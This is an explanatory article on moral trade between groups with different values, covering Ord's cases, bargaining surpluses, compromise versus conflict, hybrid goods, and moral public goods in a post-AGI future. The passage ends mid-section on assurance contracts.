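# Moral trade among groups with different values as a basis for peaceful pluralism

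## What is moral trade, and how might it keep the peace?

Moral trade is exchange between people who hold different moral views. Each gives up something that matters less to them and gets something that matters more, so both think the world is better for it. The philosopher Toby Ord named and analysed the idea in 2015. Since 2025, writers on advanced AI have proposed it on a much larger scale, as a way for groups with rival values, each backed by powerful AI, to share the future without first agreeing on what is good.

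### Two cases

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) starts with two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer in the meat industry. Paul gives a tenth of his income to charities that fight global poverty, and he eats meat mostly because it is convenient. He is a contractualist (roughly, someone who thinks morality consists of rules that people could agree on), and on his version of that view animals don't count. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will start giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Either of them can end the deal at any time, and they check in with each other about it once a year.

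Neither has changed their mind. Paul still thinks animals don't matter, but the poor now receive several hundred dollars a year because of his diet, which he considers well worth the inconvenience. Victoria used to give about $100 a year to such charities and would not have given 1 percent for the sake of the poor alone. In return for giving that much, she now gets a second vegetarian, which roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

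Those two views were fairly compatible, but the views in Ord's other case conflict directly. Rebecca believes in a right to bear arms. Her coworker Christopher doesn't, and he worries about the harm guns do. Congress is debating a gun control bill, and Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against it, while Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. An onlooker points out that the two gifts would cancel each other out. Both of them think well of Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, so they send it the whole $2,000 instead. The sums don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could each still give $1,000 to Oxfam, and he would give his other $9,000 to his campaign.

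### What counts as moral trade

Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". He calls it pure when both parties see the result as morally better, as in both cases above. In mixed moral trade, at least one party gains in self-interest instead. For example, Victoria could pay a stranger to stop eating meat, which gives her a moral improvement and the stranger money. By this definition, much ordinary charity work is mixed moral trade, since donors pay employees to do good they would not otherwise do.

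An exchange counts as moral trade only if differences in the parties' moral views make it possible, which excludes some deals that both sides approve of on moral grounds. Suppose one charity gives a spare car to another, whose web designer builds it a new website in return. Both directors may think the world is better for the swap, and they may well disagree about ethics. But Ord treats it as regular trade, because it works by giving each charity a resource it needs and would work just as well if the directors agreed about everything.

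Two people can also make a moral trade when they hold the same moral theory, if the theory gives them different aims. Mary and Susan may both believe that a person owes special care to her own family. Because they have different families, each can offer to help the other's in exchange for help with her own.

Economists already count moral preferences among a person's preferences, so they see moral trade as one kind of trade among others. Ord was struck by how little moral trade happens and how few mechanisms exist to facilitate it.

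### Fallback, Pareto improvement and surplus

Discussions of these deals often use three terms from bargaining theory. The fallback is what happens if the parties make no deal. A Pareto improvement is a change that at least one party considers better and no party considers worse. A party's moral surplus is how much better the deal is than the fallback, judged by that party's own moral view.

Putting numbers on the gun case shows how they fit together. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each value a dollar to their own campaign at +1, a dollar to the opposing campaign at −1, and a dollar to Oxfam at +0.3.

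| Where the $2,000 goes | Value to Rebecca | Value to Christopher |
|---|---|---|
| Each funds their own campaign (the fallback) | 0 | 0 |
| Both give to Oxfam | 600 | 600 |
| Rebecca funds gun rights, Christopher gives to Oxfam | 1,300 | −700 |
| Christopher funds gun control, Rebecca gives to Oxfam | −700 | 1,300 |
| Both fund gun rights | 2,000 | −2,000 |

Only the Oxfam deal is a Pareto improvement on the fallback, and it gives each of them a surplus of 600. The last row is Pareto efficient, because no other row is better for one of them without being worse for the other. But Christopher would never agree to it, since he does better with no deal. The deals that both would accept therefore depend on the fallback, so anyone who can change the fallback can influence which deal they reach.

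The third and fourth rows show why the trade is vulnerable to cheating. Rebecca does best if Christopher gives to Oxfam while she secretly funds her campaign, and the same goes for him. Each gains by cheating whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both do worse than if they had kept the deal. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Disagreement about facts can also shrink the surplus. Ord considers a case in which each side thinks its own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each side then no longer sees the fallback as pointless, but values it as much as $500 given to its own campaign with no opposition. The Oxfam deal is still better, because each side values it at $600 on the same measure. If they valued a dollar to Oxfam at less than a quarter of a dollar to their own campaign, there would be no deal.

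We only need each party's ranking of the options to identify a Pareto improvement in these numbers. Talking about the size of a surplus also assumes that some differences between options are bigger than others, which some moral views reject. The two columns aren't on a common scale, so we can't conclude from them that Rebecca and Christopher gain equally.

### Why different moral theories allow it

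Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes and mostly don't care who brings a good outcome about. They value another person's vegetarian dinner as much as their own, which makes them natural traders. But they can also be unreliable partners because, as Ord observes, under most forms of consequentialism it would be wrong to carry out one's own half of a deal if nothing enforces it and no reputation is at stake.

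Deontologists, who think in terms of duties and prohibitions, cannot agree to do something their view forbids as part of a trade, but none of the trades above requires this. A deontologist who thinks it wrong to eat meat may care much more about her own conduct than about other people's. But if her reason is that animals suffer, she has at least some reason to want others to stop too. Deontologists who refuse to lie or break promises are also good trading partners.

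The case for virtue ethicists is the weakest of the three. If what matters is being compassionate, paying for someone else's abstinence is not obviously compassionate. Ord's answer draws on Aristotle, who held that people become just by doing just acts, even if they start for the wrong reasons. Paul's vegetarian habit might in time make him kinder to animals, or he might just keep skipping meat for the sake of the poor. The argument depends on which of these happens, and that is a question about psychology.

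### From two friends to rival powers

The larger proposal applies this structure to several groups with rival values that hold power at the same time. It assumes that no group has a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all the others. It also assumes that the groups are living through a period of reflection, in which people keep working out what is good and avoid irreversible choices. Each group could fight for the future it prefers, but fighting uses up resources and the group might lose. If each can instead concede things it cares little about in return for things it cares about a lot, each may expect more from the deal than from the fight. Each then has its own reason to keep the peace, even without a guardian above them or prior agreement about morality.

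The fullest statement of the trading part of this argument is *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse. The essay comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. They turn to trade because they doubt that reflection alone will bring people together. People agree today about the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and that agreement may not survive once technology lets each group pursue its final aims directly. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and more of it may drive their views apart, just as two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close together after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

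Groups can trade without coming to share the same values. In the essay's main example, most people hold fairly ordinary ethical views and would be content with a flourishing Milky Way, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, so each gets a future close to the best it can imagine. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill's short summary of the essay, describes a version in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread outward. MacAskill thinks this kind of compromise is the most likely route to a near-best future, though far from guaranteed.

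He and Moorhouse, however, ask how good the future would be according to the correct moral view, whatever that is, which is not quite the same as asking whether it would be peaceful. Peace is in one way a lower bar, since a settlement could last for centuries and still be poor by that standard. But it is also a higher bar, because armed groups may end up at war if their deal falls through, whereas Rebecca and Christopher lose a little money. The value of moral trade also depends on what would happen without a deal. If the alternative is war, almost any division of resources is better, and the parties don't need moral trade to see that. If it is a wary peace in which each side keeps what it has, a deal must offer something better. Differences in values help it do so, which gives each side more to lose if the arrangement collapses.

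Moral trade would have to keep the peace while people reflect on what to value, and estimates of how long that would take vary widely. In 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, reports that people in the field now take seriously the idea that AI could compress the process into weeks or months. He thinks they conflate learning what is true, which AI can greatly speed up, with changing what one values, which happens only through experience and practice, on the timescale of a human life. If Torges is right, trade would have to keep the peace for at least decades, among people whose values are still changing.

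In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum discussion of a Forethought paper, a commenter called OscarD would prefer the United States and China to build one superintelligent AI together and aim it at the good. The paper had suggested that even two coexisting systems could allow comparison, healthy competition and moral trade. OscarD replies that they could equally bring war, threats and a destructive race for resources in space. A single joint system would avoid rivalry between systems, but it would require the agreement about "the good" that moral trade was supposed to make unnecessary.

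### What AI adds

AI raises the stakes of moral trade. Forethought expects that once AI can match or exceed people at most tasks, those who decide how society goes could be millions or even billions of times richer than decision-makers today. Much of that wealth would be in space, where nobody would have reached it yet. Forethought therefore pictures the parties bargaining before they settle other star systems, trading claims and options on future resources.

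AI could also do the bargaining. Most possible trades never happen because finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them costs too much. Economists call these transaction costs, and Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts privately if these costs were low. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines that every person has an AI delegate to negotiate for them. The delegate of a family with an asthmatic child might quote a price for driving a diesel truck down their street, and the truck's delegate would pay it or pick another route. Krier offers such bargaining as an alternative to control by a central authority. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also foresees AI agents that find partners, negotiate and check compliance for the people they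 represent. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, predicts that such agents will cut transaction costs dramatically.

The last addition is a way to enforce deals. Forethought suggests that superintelligence could make "iron-clad contracts" possible, so the parties would not need to trust each other. Krier suggests more modest tools, such as automated escrow (a deposit that a party forfeits by breaking the deal) and reputation systems.

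All of this is a forecast. Krier's examples also concern neighbours, insurers and delivery firms that already live under settled property rights. Rival powers have no such framework, and Krier himself sees a difficulty in their case because people with political power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later. Easier negotiation does not solve that problem.

### What the proposal needs

Moral trade can keep the peace only if the groups can gain from trading and are willing to do it. Forethought is doubtful about the gains when the dominant values are linear, meaning that twice the resources always produce twice the good, because each group may then want everything for its own purpose. Forethought also notes that a person can believe carbon offsets make the world better and still think it wrong to buy them. The same kind of objection could prevent a trade between groups.

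Each side also has to be able to check on the other. Ord distinguishes factual trust, confidence that the other party is doing what it promised, from counterfactual trust, confidence that it would not have done the same thing without the deal. Victoria can ask Paul what he had for dinner, but even Paul may not know whether he was about to give up meat anyway.

The terms must be tolerable for the weak. Any bargain depends on how much power each party holds and on what happens without a deal, so a group that would fare badly without one may accept very little. A group with no power at all may be left out of the negotiations. Extortion is a related danger, and Forethought regards it as one of the most serious. A party that doesn't care about animals can threaten to mistreat many of them unless someone who does care meets its demands. Whether or not the victim gives in, they may end up worse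 off, by their own moral view, than if the other party had never existed.

A moral trade is sure to look good only to the people who make it, and it may do harm according to other people's moral views. Ord thinks such harm is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits, provided that people of all views take part in trading. We can reasonably hope for that in a market open to everyone, but a settlement among a handful of great powers would not meet the condition.

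Finally, the parties must stay committed when circumstances change. The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished a modus vivendi from an overlapping consensus. In a modus vivendi, each side keeps the peace because doing so serves its interests at the current balance of power, which is why Rawls doubted that such a peace would last. In an overlapping consensus, each side endorses the settlement for reasons within its own moral view. A moral trade has something of both. Victoria has moral reasons for her deal with Paul, but they lapse if he goes back to eating meat.

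## When do groups with opposed values gain from trading, and how much?

Ord uses a diagram to work out when two parties have an option they both prefer to the fallback, and what they can try when there seems to be none.

### Ord's diagram

Ord considers everything the two parties could do, separately or together. Each option gets two scores, one for how choiceworthy it is on each party's moral view. Ord plots each option as a point on a graph, with one party's score on the vertical axis and the other's on the horizontal axis. If the two views mostly agree, what is good on one tends to be good on the other, so the points lie close to a line that rises from left to right. The line falls if the views are opposed.

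The Pareto optimal (or Pareto efficient) options make up the Pareto frontier, the upper right edge of the cloud of points. Ord's drawing has four such options. An impartial onlooker would hope that the parties chose one of these four, since from any other point they could make things better on one view without making them worse on the other.

Ord then marks the fallback, which is the outcome if the parties make no deal. Neither will accept anything worse by their own values, so they can only agree on points above and to the right of it. This rules out two of the four Pareto optimal options in his drawing. For any option they could agree on, the vertical distance from the fallback is one party's moral surplus and the horizontal distance is the other's. Which option they choose depends on how they bargain, and if they bargain badly they can lose much of the surplus.

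### When every option looks worse than the fallback

Sometimes there are no points above and to the right of the fallback. Ord imagines two people who plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate projects, each inspired by their own moral view. They would achieve much more by teaming up on one project. But each thinks that joining the other's project would be slightly worse than working alone on their own. Call them Nora and Sam, and suppose they score the options like this:

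| Option | Value to Nora | Value to Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Each works alone (the fallback) | 4 | 4 |
| Both work on Nora's project | 10 | 3 |
| Both work on Sam's project | 3 | 10 |
| They toss a coin to choose the project | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Nora's project, and Nora redirects some donations | 8 | 7 |

Sam won't agree to Nora's project because he gets 3 from it and 4 from working alone, and Nora won't agree to his for the same reason. If the same choice came up every week, they could alternate. For a single afternoon, they can toss a coin and both go to the winner's project, which is worth 6.5 to each of them in expectation. The odds don't have to be even. As the chance of Nora's project falls from 100 percent to zero, the value of the lottery moves gradually from her project's point on the graph to Sam's. With these numbers, they both prefer the lottery to working alone as long as Nora's chance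 is between one in seven and six in seven.

They could also use a side payment, where both work on Nora's project and in return she redirects some of her planned donations from her favourite charity to Sam's. Assuming, as in the table, that she loses 2 points by this and he gains 4, both are better off than with the coin toss. If she lost 4 points and he gained only 2, they would do better to choose Sam's project and have him redirect his donations. Ord concludes that side payments beat lotteries in cases like this, unless the value of an extra dollar changes a lot as the payment grows.

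Lotteries and side payments, like any estimate of the surplus, require knowing how strongly each group prefers one option to another, not just how it ranks them. Side payments have a further advantage for rival powers, because a lottery produces a loser who must then carry out a deal that is now worse for them than no deal. With a side payment, each side is certain to get something it wants.

### Two groups and two issues

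To see where the gains come from, suppose groups A and B disagree about two issues. A gives the first issue 9 points and the second 1 point, while B does the reverse. A group gets an issue's points only if it decides that issue. If they make no deal, they will fight for control of both issues, and each has an even chance of winning.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A decides both issues | 10 | 0 |
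| B decides both issues | 0 | 10 |
| An even chance of winning everything (the fallback) | 5 | 5 |
| Each decides the issue it cares about more | 9 | 9 |
| Each decides the issue it cares about less | 1 | 1 |

If the groups agree that each will decide the issue it cares about more, both go from 5 points to 9, though they disagree as much as before. A loses its even chance of deciding the second issue, which was worth only half a point to it, but its even chance of deciding the first becomes a certainty, which adds 4.5 points. The same is true of B with the issues reversed.

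The gain depends on how much the groups' priorities differ. If each group gave its main issue 7 points and the other issue 3, the deal would raise their scores only from 5 to 7. If both gave 5 points to each issue and still wanted opposite things, they would gain nothing from trading, because the fallback would already be on the Pareto frontier. Their scores would add up to 10 whatever happened, so anything that helped one group would hurt the other just as much.

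Even then, the groups might have reasons to make a deal. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, each group expects only 4 points from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than 4. Or they may be risk-averse, and prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 10 or nothing. But neither gain comes from a difference in moral views. Two kings who each wanted the same land would have the same reasons to divide it, so on Ord's definition such a deal is regular trade.

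Groups with directly opposed aims can also make a moral trade if they both value something else, as Rebecca and Christopher did with Oxfam.

### Compromise or winner takes all

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) argues that groups competing for power can usually expect more from a compromise than from a fight in which the winner takes everything. He imagines two groups racing to build the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human abilities, which will let the winner impose its values on everything within reach. The groups are deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of wild animals, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce that suffering even if most wildlife habitats disappear. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and each has an equal chance of winning, so the expected value of the race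 to each side is 50.

But the ecologists don't care about every animal equally. They may care more about the diversity of species than about numbers, and more about big, majestic animals than about termites. Some might even accept lifelike robots or simulated animals that don't suffer. The welfarists could therefore offer to get rid of only 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, choosing the ones the ecologists would miss least, and keep some of every species. Tomasik supposes that each side would value this deal at about 60, which is better than an expected 50.

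On a graph like Ord's, the expected results of a fight lie on a straight line between the two sides' total victories. Compromises lie on a curve that bulges out beyond that line, because each side can secure what matters most to it and give way on what matters less. Tomasik illustrates this with a curve on which the ecologists' score is 100 − *w*²/100, where *w* is the welfarists' score. An equal compromise on this curve gives each side about 62, compared with an expected 50 from a fight at even odds. Both sides can also gain when the odds are uneven. If the ecologists had an 80 percent chance of winning, a fight would be worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists, but a deal on the curve could give the ecologists 91 and the welfarists 30.

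This argument assumes that the sides roughly agree about who would win. Tomasik suggests that disagreement about the odds may be one reason people and animals fight as much as they do, and notes that each side may have an incentive to deceive the other about its strength. Groups with different priorities can still prefer a deal when both are somewhat overconfident. In the two-issue example, if both groups thought they had an 80 percent chance of winning, each would expect 8 points from a fight and would still prefer the 9 from the deal. If both put their chances at 95 percent, they would fight. If they cared about the two issues equally, and fighting did no damage, even slight overconfidence on both sides would prevent a deal.

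The argument also depends on how a group values extra resources. Tomasik describes an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. For this agent, half of all matter is worth a quarter as much as all of it, while a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth half as much, so the agent would rather fight than split the matter equally. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

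A risk-neutral group, which cares only about the average amount it expects to get, may be indifferent between a guaranteed share of resources and an equivalent chance of getting them all. Suppose one AI wants only to make paperclips, another wants only to make staples, and the paperclip maker has a two-thirds chance of winning all the resources. It has no reason to prefer a guaranteed two-thirds. Both could gain, however, if someone found a way to fit paperclips inside staples. Risk-neutral groups can also gain from trading if they need different materials. For example, the paperclip maker needs planets with iron and carbon, while a group that wants to run simulations of flourishing lives needs stars for energy, so they could exchange planets for stars.

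Risk aversion makes compromise much more attractive. Someone who only wants one immortal copy of herself would get almost everything she wants from a tiny guaranteed share, but has very little chance of winning control of everything. Only one side needs to be risk-averse, just as insurers can profit from cautious customers without being cautious themselves. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which two great powers each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1 unit. If they care about the order of magnitude of their resources, this gamble is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units, but by sharing they could have 5,000 each.

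That gain exists only if the alternative is a gamble. If both powers would otherwise live side by side, each with a secure half, they already have the benefit of certainty. The gain from different priorities doesn't depend on a gamble. If A and B would otherwise split both issues down the middle, each would get 5 points, but both could get 9 if each decided the issue it cares about more.

These examples use round numbers to show how a gain can arise, and they are little help in estimating its size in practice. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014) gives a deliberately cautious estimate. It assumes two superpowers, one of which cares slightly more about suffering. Future suffering would be *X* if that power won and 1.02*X* if its rival won, so if each is equally likely to win, expected suffering is 1.01*X*. The essay supposes that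 a compromise would reduce this to 1.009*X*, or by about one part in a thousand. The gain is small partly because the two powers are so similar. Even a certain victory for the more humane one would reduce expected suffering by only about 1 percent.

### Which values fit together

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which reasons for trade would remain in a technologically mature society. Investors trade partly because they have different expectations, but this reason might fade if superintelligent advisers bring those expectations closer together. Groups could still want different things from nature. One might want habitable planets, while another wants to preserve the most beautiful parts of the cosmos. Some could be attached to our own solar system, while others don't care where their resources are. Some could want resources soon, perhaps to help people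 who are alive now, while others are happy to wait. Groups could also have different attitudes to risks that no technology can remove. For example, it may be impossible to know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

Trade is most promising between a group with bounded values, which a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost completely, and a group with linear values. The Milky Way deal works so well because one galaxy is enough for the majority, and the utilitarians, whose values are linear, lose little by giving it up. The deal is the two-issue example with more extreme weights. Suppose the majority gives the Milky Way 99 points out of 100 and the distant galaxies 1 point, and the utilitarians do the opposite. An even chance of winning everything is then worth 50 points to each group, and the deal is worth 99.

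The utilitarians could get this deal even as a small minority, because the majority has little use for what the utilitarians want. Forethought compares them to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He has only a small fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have the money. Similarly, a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them better, provided this was cheap to do.

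The essay *Stratified Utopia* extends the Milky Way deal into a series of shells around the Earth. The resources nearest to us in space and time go to what the essay calls mundane values, such as raising children and being admired by one's peers. Distant galaxies and the far future go to exotic values, such as maximising total wellbeing. Each kind of value could be 99 percent satisfied, but the essay puts the likelihood of something like this at only about 5 percent. Resources would have to go to whoever values them most, and the division would have to last. People with mundane and exotic values would also need comparable influence and would have to keep wanting different things.

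A bounded group's gain also depends heavily on what happens if there is no trade. If the groups would fight for everything, it might lose the little it needs, so it has a lot to gain from a guarantee. If it would keep a secure half of the universe, it already has far more than it can use. It could give most of that away while losing almost nothing, and nearly double what its linear neighbour has, but the neighbour would have little to offer in return.

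The division also works only if neither group is appalled by what the other does with its share. If the majority thought the utilitarians' galaxies would be full of horrors, each galaxy it gave up would make the deal worse for the majority. Having more galaxies to divide also doesn't help when two groups need the same thing, such as two religions that want to build on the same hill in Jerusalem.

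### Hybrid goods and the twofold limit

Groups that want the same resources may still gain if they can find a hybrid good, a single use of those resources that satisfies both value systems. In Forethought's example, one group cares only about bliss and another cares mainly about wisdom. They could divide their resources between a blissful society and a wise one, or create one society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

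If both groups have linear values, the gains from trade are limited. Suppose each group controls half of all resources and sees no value in what the other does with its half. Say a group assigns a value of 100 to all resources being used in the way it thinks best. Without a deal, it gets 50. No deal can give it more than 100, so trade can at most double the value it gets.

To get close to that limit, the groups need a hybrid that is nearly ideal on both views. If they spend everything on a hybrid that each view rates 90 percent as good as the best use of resources, they each get 90. If it is 60 percent as good, they each get 60. Below 50 percent, each group would do better to spend its own half of the resources on what it values most.

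Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes the same limit using two people who have a galaxy each, one who cares about pleasure and one who cares about freedom. The hedonist could make his society freer while losing little pleasure, and the freedom lover could make hers more pleasant while losing little freedom. But even if both galaxies achieved 99.999 percent of what was possible on each view, each person would have only about twice as much value as before.

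Because the groups' scores aren't on a common scale, we can't add up their gains. Forethought suggests measuring each gain by the extra resources a group would need to do equally well without trading. On this measure, a linear group that doubles its value has gained the equivalent of its partner's entire share.

The most a group could gain depends on its share of the resources. A group with a tenth could in principle gain tenfold, but a partner with the other nine-tenths could gain only about 11 percent. With a hundred equal groups, the limit for each is a hundredfold. Reaching it would require a hybrid close to ideal for all hundred value systems, and Forethought doubts that one would exist in most cases. Many groups could gain more by jointly paying for something they all value a little.

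Groups that would otherwise work against each other can also more than double the value they get. The Oxfam deal takes Rebecca and Christopher from 0 to 600 each, even though they start with equal sums. The twofold limit applies when each group sees the other's use of resources as worthless rather than harmful.

Forethought's doubts about trade between groups with linear values rest on how likely a good hybrid is. The best use of resources on each view may be very specific, so anything that suits both may be far from the best on either. Forethought also argues that the vast majority of possible experiences provide less than half as much value per unit of resources as the very best ones. If that is right, few hybrids would provide more than half as much value as the best use of resources on both views at once. But nobody knows what the best use of a galaxy would be on any of these views, so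 the argument gives a reason to doubt such hybrids without ruling them out.

### Why similar groups can gain less

Groups with similar values sometimes find it harder to trade than groups whose values differ more. Forethought calls this a "narcissism of small differences". Suppose Annie and Bob both care most about worship, but they worship different gods, while Claudia cares most about the environment. Annie has more in common with Bob, but she can probably gain more by trading with Claudia.

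The two-issue example shows why. Suppose all three disagree about both worship and the environment. Annie and Bob each give worship 9 points and the environment 1 point, while Claudia does the reverse. If Annie decides about worship and Claudia decides about the environment, they get 9 points each. If Annie makes the same deal with Bob, she gets 9 points and he gets 1. Whatever Annie and Bob do, their scores add up to 10. A hybrid could change that, but Forethought assumes there is no way to worship both gods at once.

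The same thing could happen to people whose moral views have almost converged. Forethought points out that two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brains or machines produce them most efficiently. Each would want all the resources for a purpose the other thought mostly wasteful. Complete agreement would remove the need to trade, but two people who disagreed only about these details might have very little to offer each other.

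### If reflection makes values linear

This matters for peace because linear values could become more common. Forethought thinks that people who reflect with the help of superintelligent AI may be much more likely to adopt them. Wealth could have a similar effect even if nobody changed their mind. Forethought represents a person's preferences as *U*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *x* is her spending on ordinary personal wants and *y* is her spending on a goal she values linearly. Each extra unit of *x* adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of *y* adds the same amount.

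Suppose *f*(*x*) is 20√*x*. A unit spent on herself is then worth more to her than a unit spent on the linear goal until she has spent 100 units on herself, and less after that. If she has 100 units, she spends them all on herself and looks like someone with modest wants. If she has a million, she spends 999,900 on the linear goal.

Forethought's formula treats that goal as altruistic, but it doesn't have to be. Forethought mentions that some people might want ever more copies of themselves, collect galaxies for their own sake, or try to build bigger art installations than their rivals. *Stratified Utopia* adds that people with mundane values might tell their AI systems to make as much money as possible, and those systems would then seek distant resources that their owners never cared about. Long periods of competition might also favour whoever plans furthest ahead.

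Some people may not end up this way. A holy place on Earth can't be replaced by one in another galaxy, and a parent who wants to protect her family may refuse any process of reflection that would weaken that wish. People's behaviour today doesn't fit the formula very well either. Billionaires give away only about 6 percent of what Forethought estimates they earn on their wealth. Forethought notes that we can model people's behaviour by assuming that they spend a fixed fraction of their resources on each type of good, so that someone who became a million times richer would still spend the same fraction on her personal wants. But today's billionaires can still find new ways to spend money on themselves, so they may be a poor guide to people who own galaxies.

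If some groups kept bounded values, others could satisfy them with few resources. Forethought argues that a small fraction of all resources could give many such groups a nearly ideal future, and recommends that we aim for this. People are easier to satisfy while their wants are still modest than they will be once they are extremely rich.

Peace is harder to sustain between groups that all have linear values. They may still be able to exchange planets for stars, or find a hybrid good, but the gains could be small. Risk aversion wouldn't help either, because a group that values resources linearly and maximises expected value is indifferent between getting half for certain and an even chance of getting everything. Its main remaining reason to keep the peace is that fighting uses up and destroys resources, and new weapons could reduce those losses.

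## Can many groups jointly pay for what each values only a little?

Trade between two equal groups with linear values can at most double what each gets, unless they would otherwise work against each other. Many people can gain far more by jointly paying for something they all value, even slightly. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Possible examples are an end to extreme poverty, the survival of wild species and better treatment of farm animals.

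### From poor relief to moral public goods

The idea began with Milton Friedman (1962), who disliked most state spending but defended state poverty relief in *Capitalism and Freedom*. He wrote that poverty distressed him, and that he benefited equally from its relief whether he or someone else paid. People might therefore be willing to give if everyone else did, but give less without that assurance. Public pressure can provide the assurance in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal one. Friedman accepted this as a reason for the state to set a floor under everyone's standard of living, though he regretted replacing voluntary action with compulsion.

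Hochman and Rodgers (1969), in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution*, formalized the argument. In their example, Mutt earns $10,000, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff's income rises. Moving some money from Mutt to Jeff can then make both better off. With only two people, Mutt would probably just give Jeff the money. With many people like Mutt, each may free-ride by leaving the giving to the others. Hochman and Rodgers suggest that this free-riding may be why governments exist.

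Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, named these goods in a blog post, *Moral public goods*. He imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants. A dollar does a peasant 10,000 times as much good as it does a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about a peasant's welfare than about his own. To the noble, a dollar given away is worth a hundredth of a dollar kept, so he gives nothing. But if a tax takes a dollar from every noble, he loses one dollar and the peasants gain a thousand, which he values at ten times his loss. Christiano concludes that coercion is an "active ingredient" when the state feeds the hungry, and that private donations can't simply replace it.

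One commenter objected that these nobles are just charitable enough to support the tax but not charitable enough to give, and that real people may not be like that. But the range is wide. A noble would have to care a hundred times more about peasants before he gave voluntarily, and ten times less before he opposed the tax, a thousandfold range that equals the number of nobles. Another commenter asked why countries coordinate so much more on pollution and arms control than on foreign aid, if their citizens really want to end poverty. The commenter later acknowledged the World Bank and the international target of giving 0.7 percent of national income, but the question is still fair. People may give partly to feel generous, and they don't get that feeling from someone else's donation.

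### A million galaxies

Forethought applies the idea to an imagined case in which a million people each own one distant galaxy. Each person can fill her galaxy with simulations of herself, which Forethought calls self-sims, or with "consensium", meaning whatever best satisfies the values they all share, perhaps civilisations of happy, flourishing people. She values both linearly, so twice as much is twice as good. She values her own self-sims a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium, and she doesn't care about anyone else's self-sims.

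If a galaxy of consensium is worth 1 to her, her choices look like this:

| How she uses her galaxy | Value to her if nobody else makes consensium | Value to her if everyone else does |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sims | 1,000 | 1,000,999 |
| Consensium | 1 | 1,000,000 |

If everyone switches from self-sims to consensium, the value each person gets rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The deal only needs more than a thousand people to take part. Unlike a hybrid good, consensium doesn't become harder to design as more people join, because they all want the same thing.

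The table also shows the free-rider problem, a prisoner's dilemma with a million players. Each person gets 999 more by keeping her galaxy for self-sims, so without some way to bind them, they all keep their galaxies and get 1,000 each.

### One ruler or ten billion owners

Forethought's second example adds ordinary personal wants. Each person's utility is

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Here *x* is her spending on basics (food, shelter and luxuries), *y* is her spending on self-sims, and *g* is everyone's combined spending on consensium. There are 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend, and every good costs $1 a unit.

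| Who holds the resources | Basics | Self-sims | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who don't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Once a person has spent $*x* on basics, one more dollar of basics adds 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 at $400. After that she does better with self-sims, which add 0.025 per dollar however many she has. A dollar of consensium adds only 5 × 10⁻¹², so neither the ruler nor anyone acting alone buys any. If 10 billion people have $10,000 each, they each spend $400 on basics and $9,600 on self-sims.

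If people coordinate so that everyone contributes on the same terms, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into consensium. This adds 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to her utility. A dollar spent on self-sims adds half as much, so she stops buying them. She also stops buying basics after $100 and spends the other $9,900 on consensium. Her utility rises from 260 to 505, although she values consensium no more than before.

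Spending on consensium jumps abruptly once enough people coordinate. A person in this example values self-sims 5 billion times as much as consensium, so 4 billion people coordinating would buy none of it, while 6 billion would spend everything beyond basics on it. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. It infers that how selfish people are may matter less than we might expect, as long as most of them care a little. What they agree to fund would matter more, since people can also agree on something worthless or cruel.

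### Why conditional pledges fall short

An obvious remedy is an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay only if enough others do. Forethought was at first optimistic that advanced AI would make such contracts work, but came to think free-riding is surprisingly hard to prevent.

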